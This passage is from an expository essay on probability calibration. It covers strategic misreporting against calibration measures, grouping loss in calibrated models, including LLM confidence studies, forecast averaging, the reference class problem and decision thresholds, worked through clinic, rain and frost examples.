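The strategic forecaster gets perfect calibration but doubles the Brier score. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond contrived weather examples. For any series of independent events with probabilities not too close to 0 or 1, misreporting can greatly reduce the smooth calibration error, a variant of calibration error that treats similar forecasts alike. An honest forecaster's total error grows like the square root of the number of events, while a strategic forecaster can keep it to a power of the logarithm of that number.

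Their remedy is to calculate the smooth calibration error on a random selection of days and average it over the possible selections. Each day has a 50% chance of being included, so forecasters can no longer tell which past errors they need to offset. An honest forecaster then gets a result within a constant factor of the best achievable, however the weather behaves.

Each proper score is truthful, but combining them can lose that property. U-calibration is an attempt at a fully truthful measure that takes the worst result over all proper scores. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) explains that honesty is no longer the best policy when the measure uses this worst case.

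Full truthfulness is possible if forecasters have to submit all their forecasts before seeing any outcomes, as when a doctor assesses a batch of tumours. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) proves this with a simple construction. A short calculation shows why the batch makes such a difference. Sort the forecasts into bins, add up the errors in each bin, square the totals and add the squares. If the events are independent and their true probabilities are p_i, the expected result is

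$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)+\sum_b\Big(\sum_{i\in b}(x_i-p_i)\Big)^2$$

Forecasters cannot affect the left-hand sum, and the right-hand sum is zero if they are honest. Errors in opposite directions could cancel within a fixed bin, but averaging over many positions of the bin boundaries prevents this. The calculation fails for daily forecasts because a forecaster who has seen the earlier outcomes can choose which bin the next outcome will fall into, as the strategic forecaster does in the three-day cycle.

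Haghtalab and colleagues had left open whether a better measure could be exactly truthful for daily forecasts. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, prove that no complete and sound measure can be. Suppose that each of ten days has a 50 percent chance of rain, and that the next ten days are certain to be wet. There is a 1 in 1,024 chance that the first ten days are all dry. An honest forecaster will then have said 50 percent ten times without any rain, and should now say 100 percent. But if the forecaster keeps saying 50 percent, the record will be perfectly calibrated, with rain on ten days out of twenty. Over long enough periods, any complete and sound measure that ignores the order of the days must give the perfectly calibrated record a better score. The forecaster can therefore gain by planning to lie only in that case. The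 full proof also covers measures that take order into account.

But the gain can be tiny, because such cases are rare. Gokul and colleagues construct a measure that leaves out any calibration error small enough to be due to chance and adds a small multiple of the Brier score. Under this measure, an honest forecaster's expected penalty is higher than the lowest achievable one, but the proportional difference shrinks almost exponentially as the number of forecasts grows.

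## Different cases behind the same probability

Calibration describes averages. If 100 of the 1,000 people given a 10 percent risk of an illness fall ill, the forecasts are calibrated whether all 1,000 had similar risks or some had high risks and the rest almost none. An honest forecaster with a long record can therefore be perfectly calibrated and still be badly wrong about people whom anyone could have identified in advance as being at high or low risk.

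### A calibrated model that fails some patients

Suppose a clinic uses a model to estimate the risk of an illness. The model gives half of the patients a risk of 90 percent, which is the correct risk for each of them, and gives the other half a risk of 10 percent. One in ten patients in the second half carries a genetic marker that the clinic records but the model does not use. Typical results for 2,000 patients are as follows.

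| Patients | Number | Model's figure | Fall ill | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk half | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 90% |
| Low-risk half, with marker | 100 | 10% | 55 | 55% |
| Low-risk half, without marker | 900 | 10% | 45 | 5% |

The model gives patients in the low-risk half a 10 percent risk, and 100 of those 1,000 patients fall ill, so it is perfectly calibrated. Its accuracy is 90 percent, its AUC is 0.90 and its Brier score is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for a base-rate forecaster. Yet it gives the same 10 percent risk to patients with the marker, more than half of whom fall ill.

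In another hypothetical clinic, everyone in the low-risk half really does have a 10 percent risk. Again, 900 of the 1,000 patients given a 90 percent risk fall ill, as do 100 of the 1,000 given 10 percent. The calibration curve, accuracy, AUC, Brier score, logarithmic score and ECE depend only on the forecasts and outcomes, so they are the same in both clinics. To tell the clinics apart, you need to know something about the patients besides the model's forecasts.

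Recalibration doesn't help, because the stated probability of 10 percent already matches the observed frequency. Any other correction based only on the stated probability would give patients with and without the marker the same new probability.

*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) collects passages from well-regarded works that confuse calibrated probabilities with the true probability for each case. For example, in a 2013 textbook on predictive modelling, Max Kuhn and Kjell Johnson write that estimated probabilities should reflect the true underlying probability of the sample, and then equate this with being well calibrated.

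### Grouping loss

We can measure what the model misses by splitting the Brier score in a new way. For each case, let s be the stated probability, c the frequency of the event among all cases with the same s, and q its frequency among all cases with the same recorded features. For a patient with the marker, s and c are both 0.10 and q is 0.55. We assume that c and q are frequencies in the whole population and that the model calculates s from the recorded features.

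Among cases with the same features, the expected squared error is (s − q)² + q(1 − q), by the identity that proved the Brier score proper. To bring in c, write s − q as (s − c) + (c − q) and square it:

$$(s-q)^2=(s-c)^2+2(s-c)(c-q)+(c-q)^2$$

Now average over all cases with the same stated probability. Since s and c are the same for all of them and q averages to c, the middle term disappears. Averaging over the different stated probabilities then gives

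$$\text{expected Brier}=\underbrace{E\big[(s-c)^2\big]}_{\text{miscalibration}}+\underbrace{E\big[(c-q)^2\big]}_{\text{grouping loss}}+\underbrace{E\big[q(1-q)\big]}_{\text{remaining uncertainty}}$$

where E stands for the average over all cases. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove this and extend it to every proper score. With the Brier score, the grouping loss is the variance of q among cases with the same stated probability, averaged over the stated probabilities.

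In the clinic's low-risk half, the grouping loss is 0.1 × 0.45² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.0225. It is zero in the high-risk half, so the overall grouping loss is 0.01125. A model that used the marker correctly would lower the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.07875.

Murphy's decomposition has the same miscalibration term, so the other terms of the two decompositions must match:

$$\bar y(1-\bar y)=\text{resolution}+\text{grouping loss}+\text{remaining uncertainty}$$

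For the clinic, this is 0.25 = 0.16 + 0.01125 + 0.07875. Grouping loss is therefore the additional resolution that the recorded features would allow. Foster and Hart's refinement score is the sum of grouping loss and the remaining uncertainty, a split that *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) also describes. So a high refinement score doesn't show whether the model failed to use information in the recorded features or the events were hard to predict.

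The clinic's model achieves 93 percent of the resolution that the features allow, but the probability it gives is 45 percentage points too low for one patient in 20. Grouping loss, like calibration, is an average, so a large error that affects few people adds little to it. Measuring accuracy would hardly reveal the problem either, because using the marker would raise accuracy only from 90 to 90.5 percent.

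Charpentier and Fernandes Machado also simulated cases for which they knew q. Recalibration brought the miscalibration term close to zero but left the grouping loss almost unchanged. Giving the model another relevant feature reduced the grouping loss substantially, while rounding its forecasts to a few values increased it.

### Estimating grouping loss

Anyone with enough forecasts and outcomes can estimate c by counting. Estimating q is much harder because most combinations of features occur only once in real data. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss.

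Take all the cases with one stated probability and divide them into regions with similar features. Let n be the number of cases, n_j the number in region j and q̄_j the event frequency there. Then

$$\text{Var}(q)=\sum_j\frac{n_j}{n}(\bar q_j-c)^2+\sum_j\frac{n_j}{n}\text{Var}_j(q)$$

where Var_j(q) is the variance of q inside region j. Counting can give an estimate of the left-hand sum but not of the right-hand one. Since the right-hand sum is never negative, the left-hand sum is a lower bound. Dividing the clinic's low-risk patients by the marker captures the whole 0.0225, while dividing them by a feature unrelated to the illness captures nothing.

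To find useful regions, Perez-Lebel and colleagues sort the forecasts into bins and split each bin's cases in two. They use one part to fit a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions chosen to separate cases with different event frequencies. They then count each region's events in the other part, so that chance patterns in the first part don't inflate the result.

They also correct for two sources of spurious variation. The first is chance, which makes the frequencies in small regions differ. If 1,000 patients each had a 10 percent risk and we divided them at random into 50 regions of 20, the frequencies would have a variance of about 0.0044, a fifth of the real variance in the clinic's low-risk half. The second is wide bins. A wide bin might combine forecasts of 55 and 95 percent, and the event should happen more often after the higher forecast. In simulations with a known grouping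 loss, the corrected estimate was close to the true value when the regions were small enough, while the uncorrected estimate was much too high.

In 2022 they applied the method to 15 image classifiers trained on ordinary photographs. On 30,000 images in other styles, such as paintings, tattoos and origami, most of the classifiers showed substantial grouping loss, even after recalibration. On ordinary photographs, the classifiers showed little or no measurable grouping loss. After recalibration, one of them, ConvNeXt Tiny, was calibrated overall but strongly overconfident about some kinds of image and underconfident about others. On inspection, these groups of images seemed to differ in style or realism.

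The results for language were similar. Perez-Lebel and colleagues trained the language model BART to recognise five topics in questions from Yahoo Answers. They found grouping loss when they tested it on five other topics, but no evidence of any on the five it had learned. Both results suggest that grouping loss is worse when a model meets unfamiliar material. But the method gives only a lower bound, so a low estimate does not rule out grouping loss.

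Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues extended this work to models that write their own answers in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024). They asked Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023, for the birth dates of about 5,000 people, and calculated its confidence from how consistent its answers were when they repeated the question. The overall calibration curve was close to the diagonal, but when they split the people by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

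Yet their estimate of the grouping loss for birth dates was small, about a sixth of the already low miscalibration term. The regions may have missed some of the variation, but averaging could also explain the small estimate, since an error of 45 percentage points that affects 1 percent of cases adds only 0.002 to a Brier score. The overall grouping loss is therefore no substitute for checking the groups one cares about. One remedy is multicalibration, which requires calibration within many groups at once. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) supports it with the example of a model that is perfectly calibrated overall but overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals.

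Later work makes part of the estimation easier. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) shows that estimating refinement is about as hard as estimating calibration error, because the two add up to the average score, which is easy to estimate. But a refinement estimate doesn't separate grouping loss from the remaining uncertainty. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest using the predictions of a more powerful model in place of q. The estimate will be too low if that model also ignores the marker, and may be too high if its predictions contain random errors. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) uses the 2022 estimator to bound how much grouping loss worsens decisions made with a calibrated model.

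### Why averaging breaks calibration

Two calibrated forecasters may each know something the other doesn't, so each has a grouping loss relative to their combined information. Averaging their forecasts seems a natural way to reduce this loss, and it usually improves the Brier score. But the average is not calibrated, as in the earlier example of two rain forecasters.

To see why, let a and b be two calibrated forecasts of the same event and m their average. Someone who announces m expects a Brier score of

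$$m(1-m)=\frac{a(1-a)+b(1-b)}{2}+\frac{(a-b)^2}{4}$$

The fraction to the left of the plus sign is the average of the two forecasters' expected scores. Because both are calibrated, it also equals the average of their actual scores over many cases. But m's squared error is lower than the average of theirs by (a − b)²/4, as we saw when two peers split the difference. So over many cases, m's actual score is better than its expected score by the average of (a − b)²/2. A calibrated forecaster's actual and expected scores match over many cases, so m can be calibrated only if the two forecasters always agree.

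The average is underconfident because disagreement increases its uncertainty while also improving its accuracy. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves a general version of this result, in which the underconfidence is twice the expected disagreement. In the rain example, the forecaster who averages expects a score of 0.19 and gets 0.13.

In that example, when both forecasters say 20 percent, their average is also 20 percent, yet it rains on only 6 percent of those days. The second forecast is further evidence against rain, but averaging treats it as a repetition of the first.

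Recalibrating the average would fix this example completely, by changing 20 to 6 and 80 to 94. Ranjan and Gneiting generally recommend recalibrating averages and propose a flexible curve for doing it. But averaging may lose information that recalibration can't recover. Forecasts of 50 and 50 have the same average as forecasts of 90 and 10, even if the event is much more common after one pair than the other.

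*Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) describes combining forecasters' information, rather than their forecasts, as the ideal. Suppose two doctors each put the chance of an illness at 70 percent, and half of all such patients have it. If both doctors relied on the same test, the combined probability is still 70 percent. If they relied on different tests whose errors are independent, we can multiply the odds, which gives 49 to 9, or about 84 percent. The doctors' figures are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those figures can be right in both. We also need to know what the doctors saw, or how often similar past patients were ill when both doctors said 70 percent.

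Averaging can still be a good choice in practice. Real forecasters are often overconfident, and Gneiting and Ranjan explain that averaging helps by making their forecasts less extreme. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) warns that averaging very different forecasts can instead produce an underconfident one, and lists alternatives such as discarding some forecasts before averaging. Recalibration can also make forecasts worse when data are limited. When Charpentier and Fernandes Machado averaged two credit risk models on a German dataset, recalibrating the average worsened its Brier score from 0.17 to 0.18 and its logarithmic score from 0.52 to 0.75.

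### Whether there is a true probability to miss

One could argue that the model in the clinic example has missed nothing, because individual patients may have no true probability of falling ill. The example treats patients with the marker as having a risk of 55 percent, but each of them either falls ill or doesn't, and nobody can repeat a patient's life to count how often it happens.

We have good reasons to doubt that an individual has a single true probability. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) traces the doubt to John Venn, who observed in 1866 that every individual belongs to indefinitely many classes. A 65-year-old woman with high blood pressure may also be a former smoker and a retired teacher, and the death rate may differ between these groups. This is the reference class problem, and *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) reports the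 philosopher Alan Hájek's argument that basically every interpretation of probability faces some version of it.

Stern illustrates the problem with six patients, three of whom will have a medical event. A method puts two of those three and one other patient in a high-risk group. It is calibrated if it gives each patient in that group a risk of two thirds and each of the other patients a risk of one third. The nine possible groupings of this kind have the same calibration and ranking ability, but no patient is in the high-risk group in all nine.

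Adding more detail about a person doesn't clearly lead to a single probability. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid considers whether a man called Sam has a "deep" risk of dying within a year, given everything there is to know about him. As we add details, fewer people match Sam, until only he is left. There is little evidence that the death rate among those who match him stabilizes before then, and Dawid concludes that objective individual risks do not exist.

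The argument about grouping loss, however, does not need individual risks, because the derivation used only frequencies in groups. Of the 100 patients with the marker, 55 fell ill, and the clinic can count them without deciding whether any single patient had a true risk. Dawid makes a similar point about forecasts based on more and less information. Across the cases where a valid forecast based on less information is 40 percent, the valid forecasts based on more information vary but average 40 percent in the long run. He adds that anyone who has the additional information should use it.

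This makes grouping loss depend on which features we count. If the features included enough detail to determine who would fall ill, q would always be 0 or 1. The grouping loss would then be 0.09, the model's entire Brier score, and no uncertainty would remain. Nobody could have had all of those details, so it would be unreasonable to criticise the clinic's model for lacking them, but it is reasonable to criticise it for ignoring a marker that the clinic had on record.

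Both 55 percent and 10 percent are correct frequencies for groups these patients belong to, but 55 percent is the better figure for them because using the marker improves the expected score for the patients as a whole. A finer division can never make the expected score worse when the frequencies are exact, but it can when they are estimated from limited records. If the clinic estimates the risk for marked patients from n earlier ones, its average squared error is 0.2475/n, compared with 0.2025 if it keeps using 10 percent. The narrower group is therefore the better choice on average with as few as two earlier patients. If the marker raised the risk only to 12 percent, the clinic would need about 265. Dawid describes this as a trade-off between incisiveness and robustness, and suggests that courts might reasonably base risk assessments on a few simple characteristics.

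Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, goes further and argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem. On this view, every probability comes from a chosen method that simplifies the situation and calculates a number. We should choose a method that is likely to be calibrated on the sets of cases that matter to us. A clinic deciding how to treat patients with the marker therefore needs a model that is calibrated among those patients, which its present model is not.

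The choice of method is also less arbitrary than Stern's six patients suggest, because data can settle many disagreements between methods. Stern reports a comparison of two models that predicted deaths among 11,320 intensive-care patients. The models were similarly well calibrated and ranked patients by risk about equally well, but their predictions differed by more than 20 percentage points for 19.8 percent of the patients. Stern concludes from such cases that valid methods can give the same person very different risks.

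Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, prove that if two models disagree by a lot about many people, the data will show that at least one of them is wrong. In the intensive-care example, the models' predictions were more than 20 points apart for about 2,240 patients, so one of the models must have given the higher figure to at least 1,120 of them. Among those patients, the models' average predictions differ by more than 20 points, so the actual death rate must be more than 10 points away from at least one of the averages. Correcting the worse model for that group would lower its Brier score by at least about 0.001. The same step can be repeated for other large disagreements, but only a limited number of times because the score cannot fall below zero, and by the end the two models agree about almost everyone.

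Such agreement doesn't prove that the models have found true individual probabilities. As Roth and colleagues point out, a world where every day has a 50 percent chance of rain produces the same data as one where God chose the rainy days at random before time began. Similarly, the clinic cannot tell from its records whether each patient with the marker had a 55 percent risk, or whether 55 of them were bound to fall ill and the other 45 to stay well. In either case, 10 percent is the wrong figure for a low-risk patient if the clinic knows only that they carry the marker.

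## Decisions made from calibrated probabilities

If a patient's risk is 55 percent, a forecast of 10 percent does harm only if it changes a decision, such as the doctor's choice of treatment. To judge whether probabilities are good enough to act on, we therefore need to know what people decide with them and how much harm their mistakes do. Calibration offers a guarantee about these decisions, but only to people who decide using the forecast alone.

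### From costs to a threshold

Suppose you have to decide whether to take a precaution against some event. You can go wrong by acting when the event doesn't happen (a false alarm) or by failing to act when it does (a miss). Let a be the loss from a false alarm and m the loss from a miss, each compared with the right choice in the same circumstances. If the precaution is a biopsy, for example, m is how much worse off a patient with cancer would be without it, taking into account that the biopsy itself is unpleasant.

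If the event has probability p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)a and not acting has an expected cost of pm. Acting is at least as good when (1 − p)a ≤ pm, which rearranges to

$$p\ \ge\ t=\frac{a}{a+m}$$

The number t is the decision threshold. In an example from Höltgen, carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 1 and getting caught in the rain without one is a loss of 3, so you should take the umbrella if the chance of rain is at least 25 percent. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent.

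Only the ratio of the losses affects the threshold, so we can scale them to add up to 1. The loss is then t for a false alarm and 1 − t for a miss.

### What calibration guarantees

Take all the days with the same forecast x, and let c be the fraction of them on which it rained. Acting on all of these days costs t(1 − c) per day, and never acting costs (1 − t)c. The difference is

$$t(1-c)-(1-t)c=t-c$$

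so acting is the better policy exactly when c is at least t. If the forecaster is calibrated, c equals x, and you can simply compare the forecast with your threshold.

If the forecaster isn't calibrated, it is better to compare c, rather than x, with the threshold t, which means using the recalibrated forecasts. This reduces the loss by |c − t| per day when x and c fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and leads to the same decision on all other days. Recalibrated forecasts therefore do at least as well as the originals in hindsight for every threshold, as the statistician Mark Schervish proved in the 1980s. The guarantee applies only in hindsight because c comes from the finished record, and frequencies from a short record may be a poor guide to the next one.

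In their 2025 paper on decisions, Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the whole population. No rule that uses only the forecast has a lower expected loss than recalibrating and then applying the threshold t. Even odd rules, such as acting only on forecasts between 30 and 40 percent, do no better.

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) extends the guarantee to choices among any number of actions and proves the converse, that only calibrated forecasts are safe to take literally in every decision. For example, with two actions, if it rains on 50 percent of the days with a forecast of 70 percent, someone with a threshold of 60 percent will act on those days and lose 0.1 on average. Whenever a forecast differs from the frequency, anyone whose threshold lies between them will decide wrongly.

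A public forecaster, whose users have many different thresholds, therefore has good reason to be calibrated at every figure. A user with a single threshold needs much less, since a miscalibrated forecast leads to the same decision if it falls on the same side of that threshold as the true frequency. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) examines a weaker condition based on this, called decision calibration. A user with a single threshold can also correct for miscalibration by moving the threshold. If it rains on 60 percent of days with a forecast of 80 percent, and higher forecasts never go with less rain, someone who wants to act when the chance of rain is at least 60 percent can act when the forecast is at least 80 percent.

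### Why resolution cannot replace calibration

Forecaster C, who says only 0 or 100 percent, had the best Brier score and by far the highest resolution of the three rain forecasters compared earlier. Suppose the loss is 0.03 for a false alarm and 0.97 for a miss, as it might be for someone deciding whether to cover an irreplaceable statue. The threshold for covering it is then a 3 percent chance of rain.

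Someone who takes C literally acts on the 20 days with a forecast of 100 percent, four of which stay dry, and does nothing on the other 80, four of which are wet. The total loss is 4 × 0.03 + 4 × 0.97 = 4.0. Someone who follows A, the base-rate forecaster, hears 20 percent every morning and acts every day. That produces 80 false alarms but a total loss of only 2.4, so A is the better adviser here even though it knows nothing about the day's weather.

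The comparison looks very different at other thresholds. The table gives the cost over the 100 days for someone who takes each forecast literally.

| Threshold | A | B | C | C after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 0.30 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.50 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.90 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

C's users make four false alarms and four misses whatever their threshold, so their total loss is always 4.0. They do better than A's users if their threshold is between 5 and 80 percent, which are C's two recalibrated forecasts, and worse outside that range. After recalibration, C is no worse than A or B at any threshold.

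Some miscalibrated forecasts are safe to use even without correction. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) describes a forecaster who predicts rain or no rain with certainty, and correctly, on 99 percent of days. On the other days, the forecaster gives a 49 percent chance of rain when the frequency is 51 percent, or 51 percent when it is 49 percent. Whatever the decision, a person using these forecasts does at least as well as one using a calibrated forecast of 50 percent every day. The harm from miscalibration depends on where it occurs and how much information the forecasts carry.

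The Brier score gives C credit for doing well at most thresholds. Suppose that users' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When it rains, a forecast of x causes a miss for everyone whose threshold is above x, and when it stays dry it causes a false alarm for everyone else. The average costs are

$$\int_x^1(1-t)\,dt=\frac{(1-x)^2}{2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\int_0^x t\,dt=\frac{x^2}{2}$$

which is half the Brier score in either case. C's Brier score of 0.08 matches a cost of 0.04 per day. Philosophers usually mean a result of this kind by "Schervish's theorem". As the philosopher Benjamin Anders Levinstein explains it, averaging the losses from the decisions you might make with a credence produces the standard measures of inaccuracy. A good Brier score is therefore a promise about an average over many kinds of user, and the owner of the statue is only one of them.

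Calibrated forecasters can also suit different users. B and D, whose Brier scores are equal, illustrate this:

| Threshold | Cost of following B | Cost of following D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.40 | 8.0 | 12.0 |

D's certain dry days help people who would otherwise always take precautions, and B's likely wet days help people who act only on strong evidence. DeGroot and Fienberg's numerical test measures this benefit by averaging how far the forecasts fall short of a cut-off. For a calibrated forecaster, that average is the amount per day that a user who acts at that cut-off saves compared with always acting. Feng and colleagues measure how much more useful one calibrated forecaster can be than another by taking twice the largest difference between their averages.

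### Regret after recalibration

If a calibrated forecast is all you have, no decision rule does better than treating it as the correct probability for each case. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) describes users as able to act on a calibrated predictor in this way, while noting that calibration is a strictly weaker property than giving the correct probability for each case. Because of this difference, a rule that uses all the recorded information can lead to much better decisions than one that uses only the forecast.

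Let q be the frequency of the event among cases with the same recorded features, as in the clinic example. Write K(x), K(c) and K(q) for the average cost of acting whenever the stated probability, the recalibrated probability or q reaches the threshold. Perez-Lebel and colleagues split the total regret into two parts:

$$K(x)-K(q)=\underbrace{K(x)-K(c)}_{\text{miscalibration}}+\underbrace{K(c)-K(q)}_{\text{grouping}}$$

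Neither part can be negative. Recalibration removes the miscalibration part and leaves the grouping part unchanged. The grouping part comes from cases where q and c are on opposite sides of the threshold t, and each such case adds |q − t|.

The clinic's model is perfectly calibrated, so all its regret comes from grouping. Suppose the clinic treats patients whose predicted risk is at least 30 percent. It leaves the 100 patients with the genetic marker untreated because the model gives them a risk of 10 percent. Fifty-five of them fall ill, at a loss of 0.7 each, for a total of 38.5. Treating all 100 would have included 45 who would have stayed healthy, at a loss of 0.3 each, for a total of 13.5. The regret is the difference, 25, or 0.25 per patient with the marker.

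If the treatment is riskier and the threshold is 60 percent, the model's error does no harm. The clinic correctly withholds treatment from patients with a risk of 55 percent, even though the model's estimate of their risk is wrong. At a threshold of 8 percent, the error harms different patients. The clinic treats everyone in the low-risk half, including 900 patients without the marker who shouldn't be treated because their risk is only 5 percent.

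| Threshold | Patients who get the wrong decision | Regret per 1,000 low-risk patients | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 900 without the marker | 27 | 4.5 | 66 |
| 0.10 | 900 without the marker | 45 | 22.5 | 75 |
| 0.30 | 100 with the marker | 25 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 0.60 | None | 0 | 0 | 11 |

The grouping loss among these patients is 0.0225 in every row, so it doesn't determine the regret by itself. The grouping loss measures how much the risks vary around their average, while the regret depends on how many risks cross the threshold and by how far.

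Perez-Lebel and colleagues show what the grouping loss does imply. For cases with the same forecast, the regret is at least G − V, where G is their grouping loss and

$$V=\begin{cases}c\,(t-c)&\text{if }c<t\\(1-c)(c-t)&\text{if }c\ge t\end{cases}$$

(If G is smaller than V, the lower bound is zero.) V is the largest variance the risks can have without any of them crossing the threshold. When c is below t, this happens if every patient has a risk of either 0 or just under t. Any further variation must put someone on the wrong side. The regret is also at most

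$$\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{G+(c-t)^2}-|c-t|\right)$$

The last two columns of the table apply these formulas to the clinic. At a threshold of 0.3, the actual regret equals the upper bound, the most that the clinic's grouping loss allows. Grouping loss can cause the most regret when the calibrated probability c is at the threshold, because any variation in the true probabilities then puts some people on the wrong side of it. Even a small grouping loss can matter there, since a value of 0.01 allows a regret of up to 0.05 per case.

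Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested whether these quantities are useful in practice, using six pre-trained language models and 14 hate speech datasets. A platform loses reputation if it misses hate speech, and loses content and users if it removes harmless posts. The experiment covered 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99 to represent platforms that weigh these losses differently.

The miscalibration regret estimated from each calibration curve accounted for 88 percent of the variation in the benefit of actually recalibrating the model (r² = 0.88). ECE and three other measures of calibration error had very little correlation with that benefit, because they include errors that don't change any decision at the threshold in use.

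Of the five recalibration methods tested, isotonic regression, a simple method that fits a curve that never slopes downward, improved decisions the most. Further gains required methods that use the text again, such as retraining the model's last layer. The estimated grouping regret explained about half the variation in these further gains, whereas ECE, AUC and the Brier score each explained a tenth or less. The two regret estimates together had an r² of 0.83 with the total gain from retraining the last layer.

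The grouping estimate is the less dependable of the two. It is the midpoint of the lower and upper bounds, which may be far apart, and it relies on an estimate of grouping loss that captures only part of the true value. Still, it gives a developer some idea of whether an improvement that needs a lot of computing time is worth making before they start. For example, training an extra model of one kind took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression.

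### Stakes that vary from case to case

So far, every false alarm has done the same amount of harm, and so has every miss. When the stakes vary, a person can use calibrated forecasts correctly and still be badly wrong about the overall outcome.

Höltgen asks what forecasts must be like for people to predict the total utility they will receive. The answer is calibration on sets of equal utility. Let u_i(1) be how good or bad it is for you if event i happens. For every value u, the forecasts must satisfy

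$$\sum_{i:\,u_i(1)=u}p_i=\sum_{i:\,u_i(1)=u}y_i$$

and the same must hold for the sets of cases where u_i(0), the utility if the event doesn't happen, is equal. The proof only needs counting. Your total utility is each possible value multiplied by the number of times you receive it, and the condition says that the forecasts add up to the right number. The sum of your expected utilities then equals the total you actually get. If the condition holds for two policies, the one with the higher expected total will also turn out better.

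Ordinary calibration is enough when the stakes are the same every day. In the umbrella example, your utility depends on the weather and on whether you took the umbrella, which depends only on the forecast. Days with equal utility then consist of whole groups of days with equal forecasts, so if each group is calibrated, the groups are also calibrated when combined. Höltgen thinks this is why calibration at each stated probability has become so prominent. But if umbrellas are less useful in strong wind, utility also depends on wind speed, and calibration at each forecast is no longer enough.

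Suppose a fruit farmer gets a forecast of a 10 percent chance of frost on each of 100 nights, and there is frost on ten of them. Heating the orchard costs 1 per night. Frost in an unheated orchard does damage worth 8 when the trees are in blossom and 2 at other times. Heating is worthwhile when the chance of frost is above 12.5 percent on blossom nights and above 50 percent on other nights, so at 10 percent the farmer never heats.

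| Nights | Number | Frosts | Damage per frost | Expected loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In blossom | 20 | 6 | 8 | 16 | 48 |
| Other | 80 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 8 |
| All | 100 | 10 | | 32 | 56 |

The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, yet the farmer loses 56 instead of the expected 32. On blossom nights, the forecast probabilities add up to two frosts, but six occur. Heating on all of those nights would have cost 20 and prevented a loss of 48.

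The harm arises because the forecast errors are correlated with the stakes. The chance of frost was 30 percent on 20 of the nights and 5 percent on the other 80. Suppose the 20 riskier nights had been spread evenly over the year, so that four of them fell in blossom time. The expected number of frosts in blossom time would be 4 × 0.3 + 16 × 0.05 = 2, as forecast, and the farmer could expect to lose 32. The grouping loss is 0.01 in both versions. The farmer would still benefit from better forecasts in the second version, but the existing ones would no longer misstate the year's expected losses.

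A forecaster can't easily prevent this, because the stakes depend on the user, and a neighbouring farm may grow a crop that flowers in another month. Höltgen points out that comparing every possible combination of decisions would require forecasts that were always either 0 or 100 percent and always right, so the condition is realistic only for comparing a limited set of sensible policies.

Juan Perdomo and Benjamin Recht argued in 2025 that calibration does little more than give forecasters and users a shared interpretation of the numbers. Höltgen replies, among other things, that a calibrated forecaster leads to better decisions than a miscalibrated one who separates the cases equally well. Forecaster C is an example of this. At a threshold of 3 percent, recalibration reduces the cost from 4.0 to 2.4 without adding any information about the weather, so a shared interpretation is useful to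 someone who acts on the forecasts.

Höltgen's account fits rare, high-stakes decisions less well. Someone choosing a treatment for breast cancer may face only one such choice in a lifetime, and a probability for a single case cannot be calibrated unless it is near 0 or 1. Höltgen holds that a method's good record still gives some reason to trust its probability for a single case, but that more caution may be sensible when the stakes are high and outcomes won't average out over many decisions. Total utility may also be the wrong goal. For example, someone who cares only about avoiding the worst outcome should carry an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above zero.

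### Users with information of their own

The guarantee for calibrated forecasts applies to someone who knows nothing about the case except the forecast. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, argued in a 2024 post on the blog *Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science* that stated this way, the result can seem "to border on tautological". The guarantee also fits poorly with the reasons for keeping human experts involved. A computer could compare the model's figure with a threshold, but hospitals expect a doctor to notice things the model can't, such as a patient's mood, or to realise that the model's assumptions no longer hold.

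Hullman adds that doctors may have to defend individual decisions in court, where they need to show that nobody could have done better with the information available. Calibration doesn't help with that, since several calibrated models can give the same patient different probabilities.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023), prove that a rational expert using a calibrated model may still be unable to make the best decisions. They assume that if a rational doctor would treat a patient given the doctor's own confidence and the model's, the doctor would also treat the patient if either were higher. They show that for some populations, every policy that fits this assumption is worse than the best policy, even though the model is perfectly calibrated and the doctor's confidence is a sensible guide.

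An invented example shows how this can happen. Each cell of the table contains 100 patients.

| | Model's figure: 40% | Model's figure: 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor thinks illness unlikely | 35 ill | 25 ill |
| Doctor thinks illness likely | 45 ill | 95 ill |

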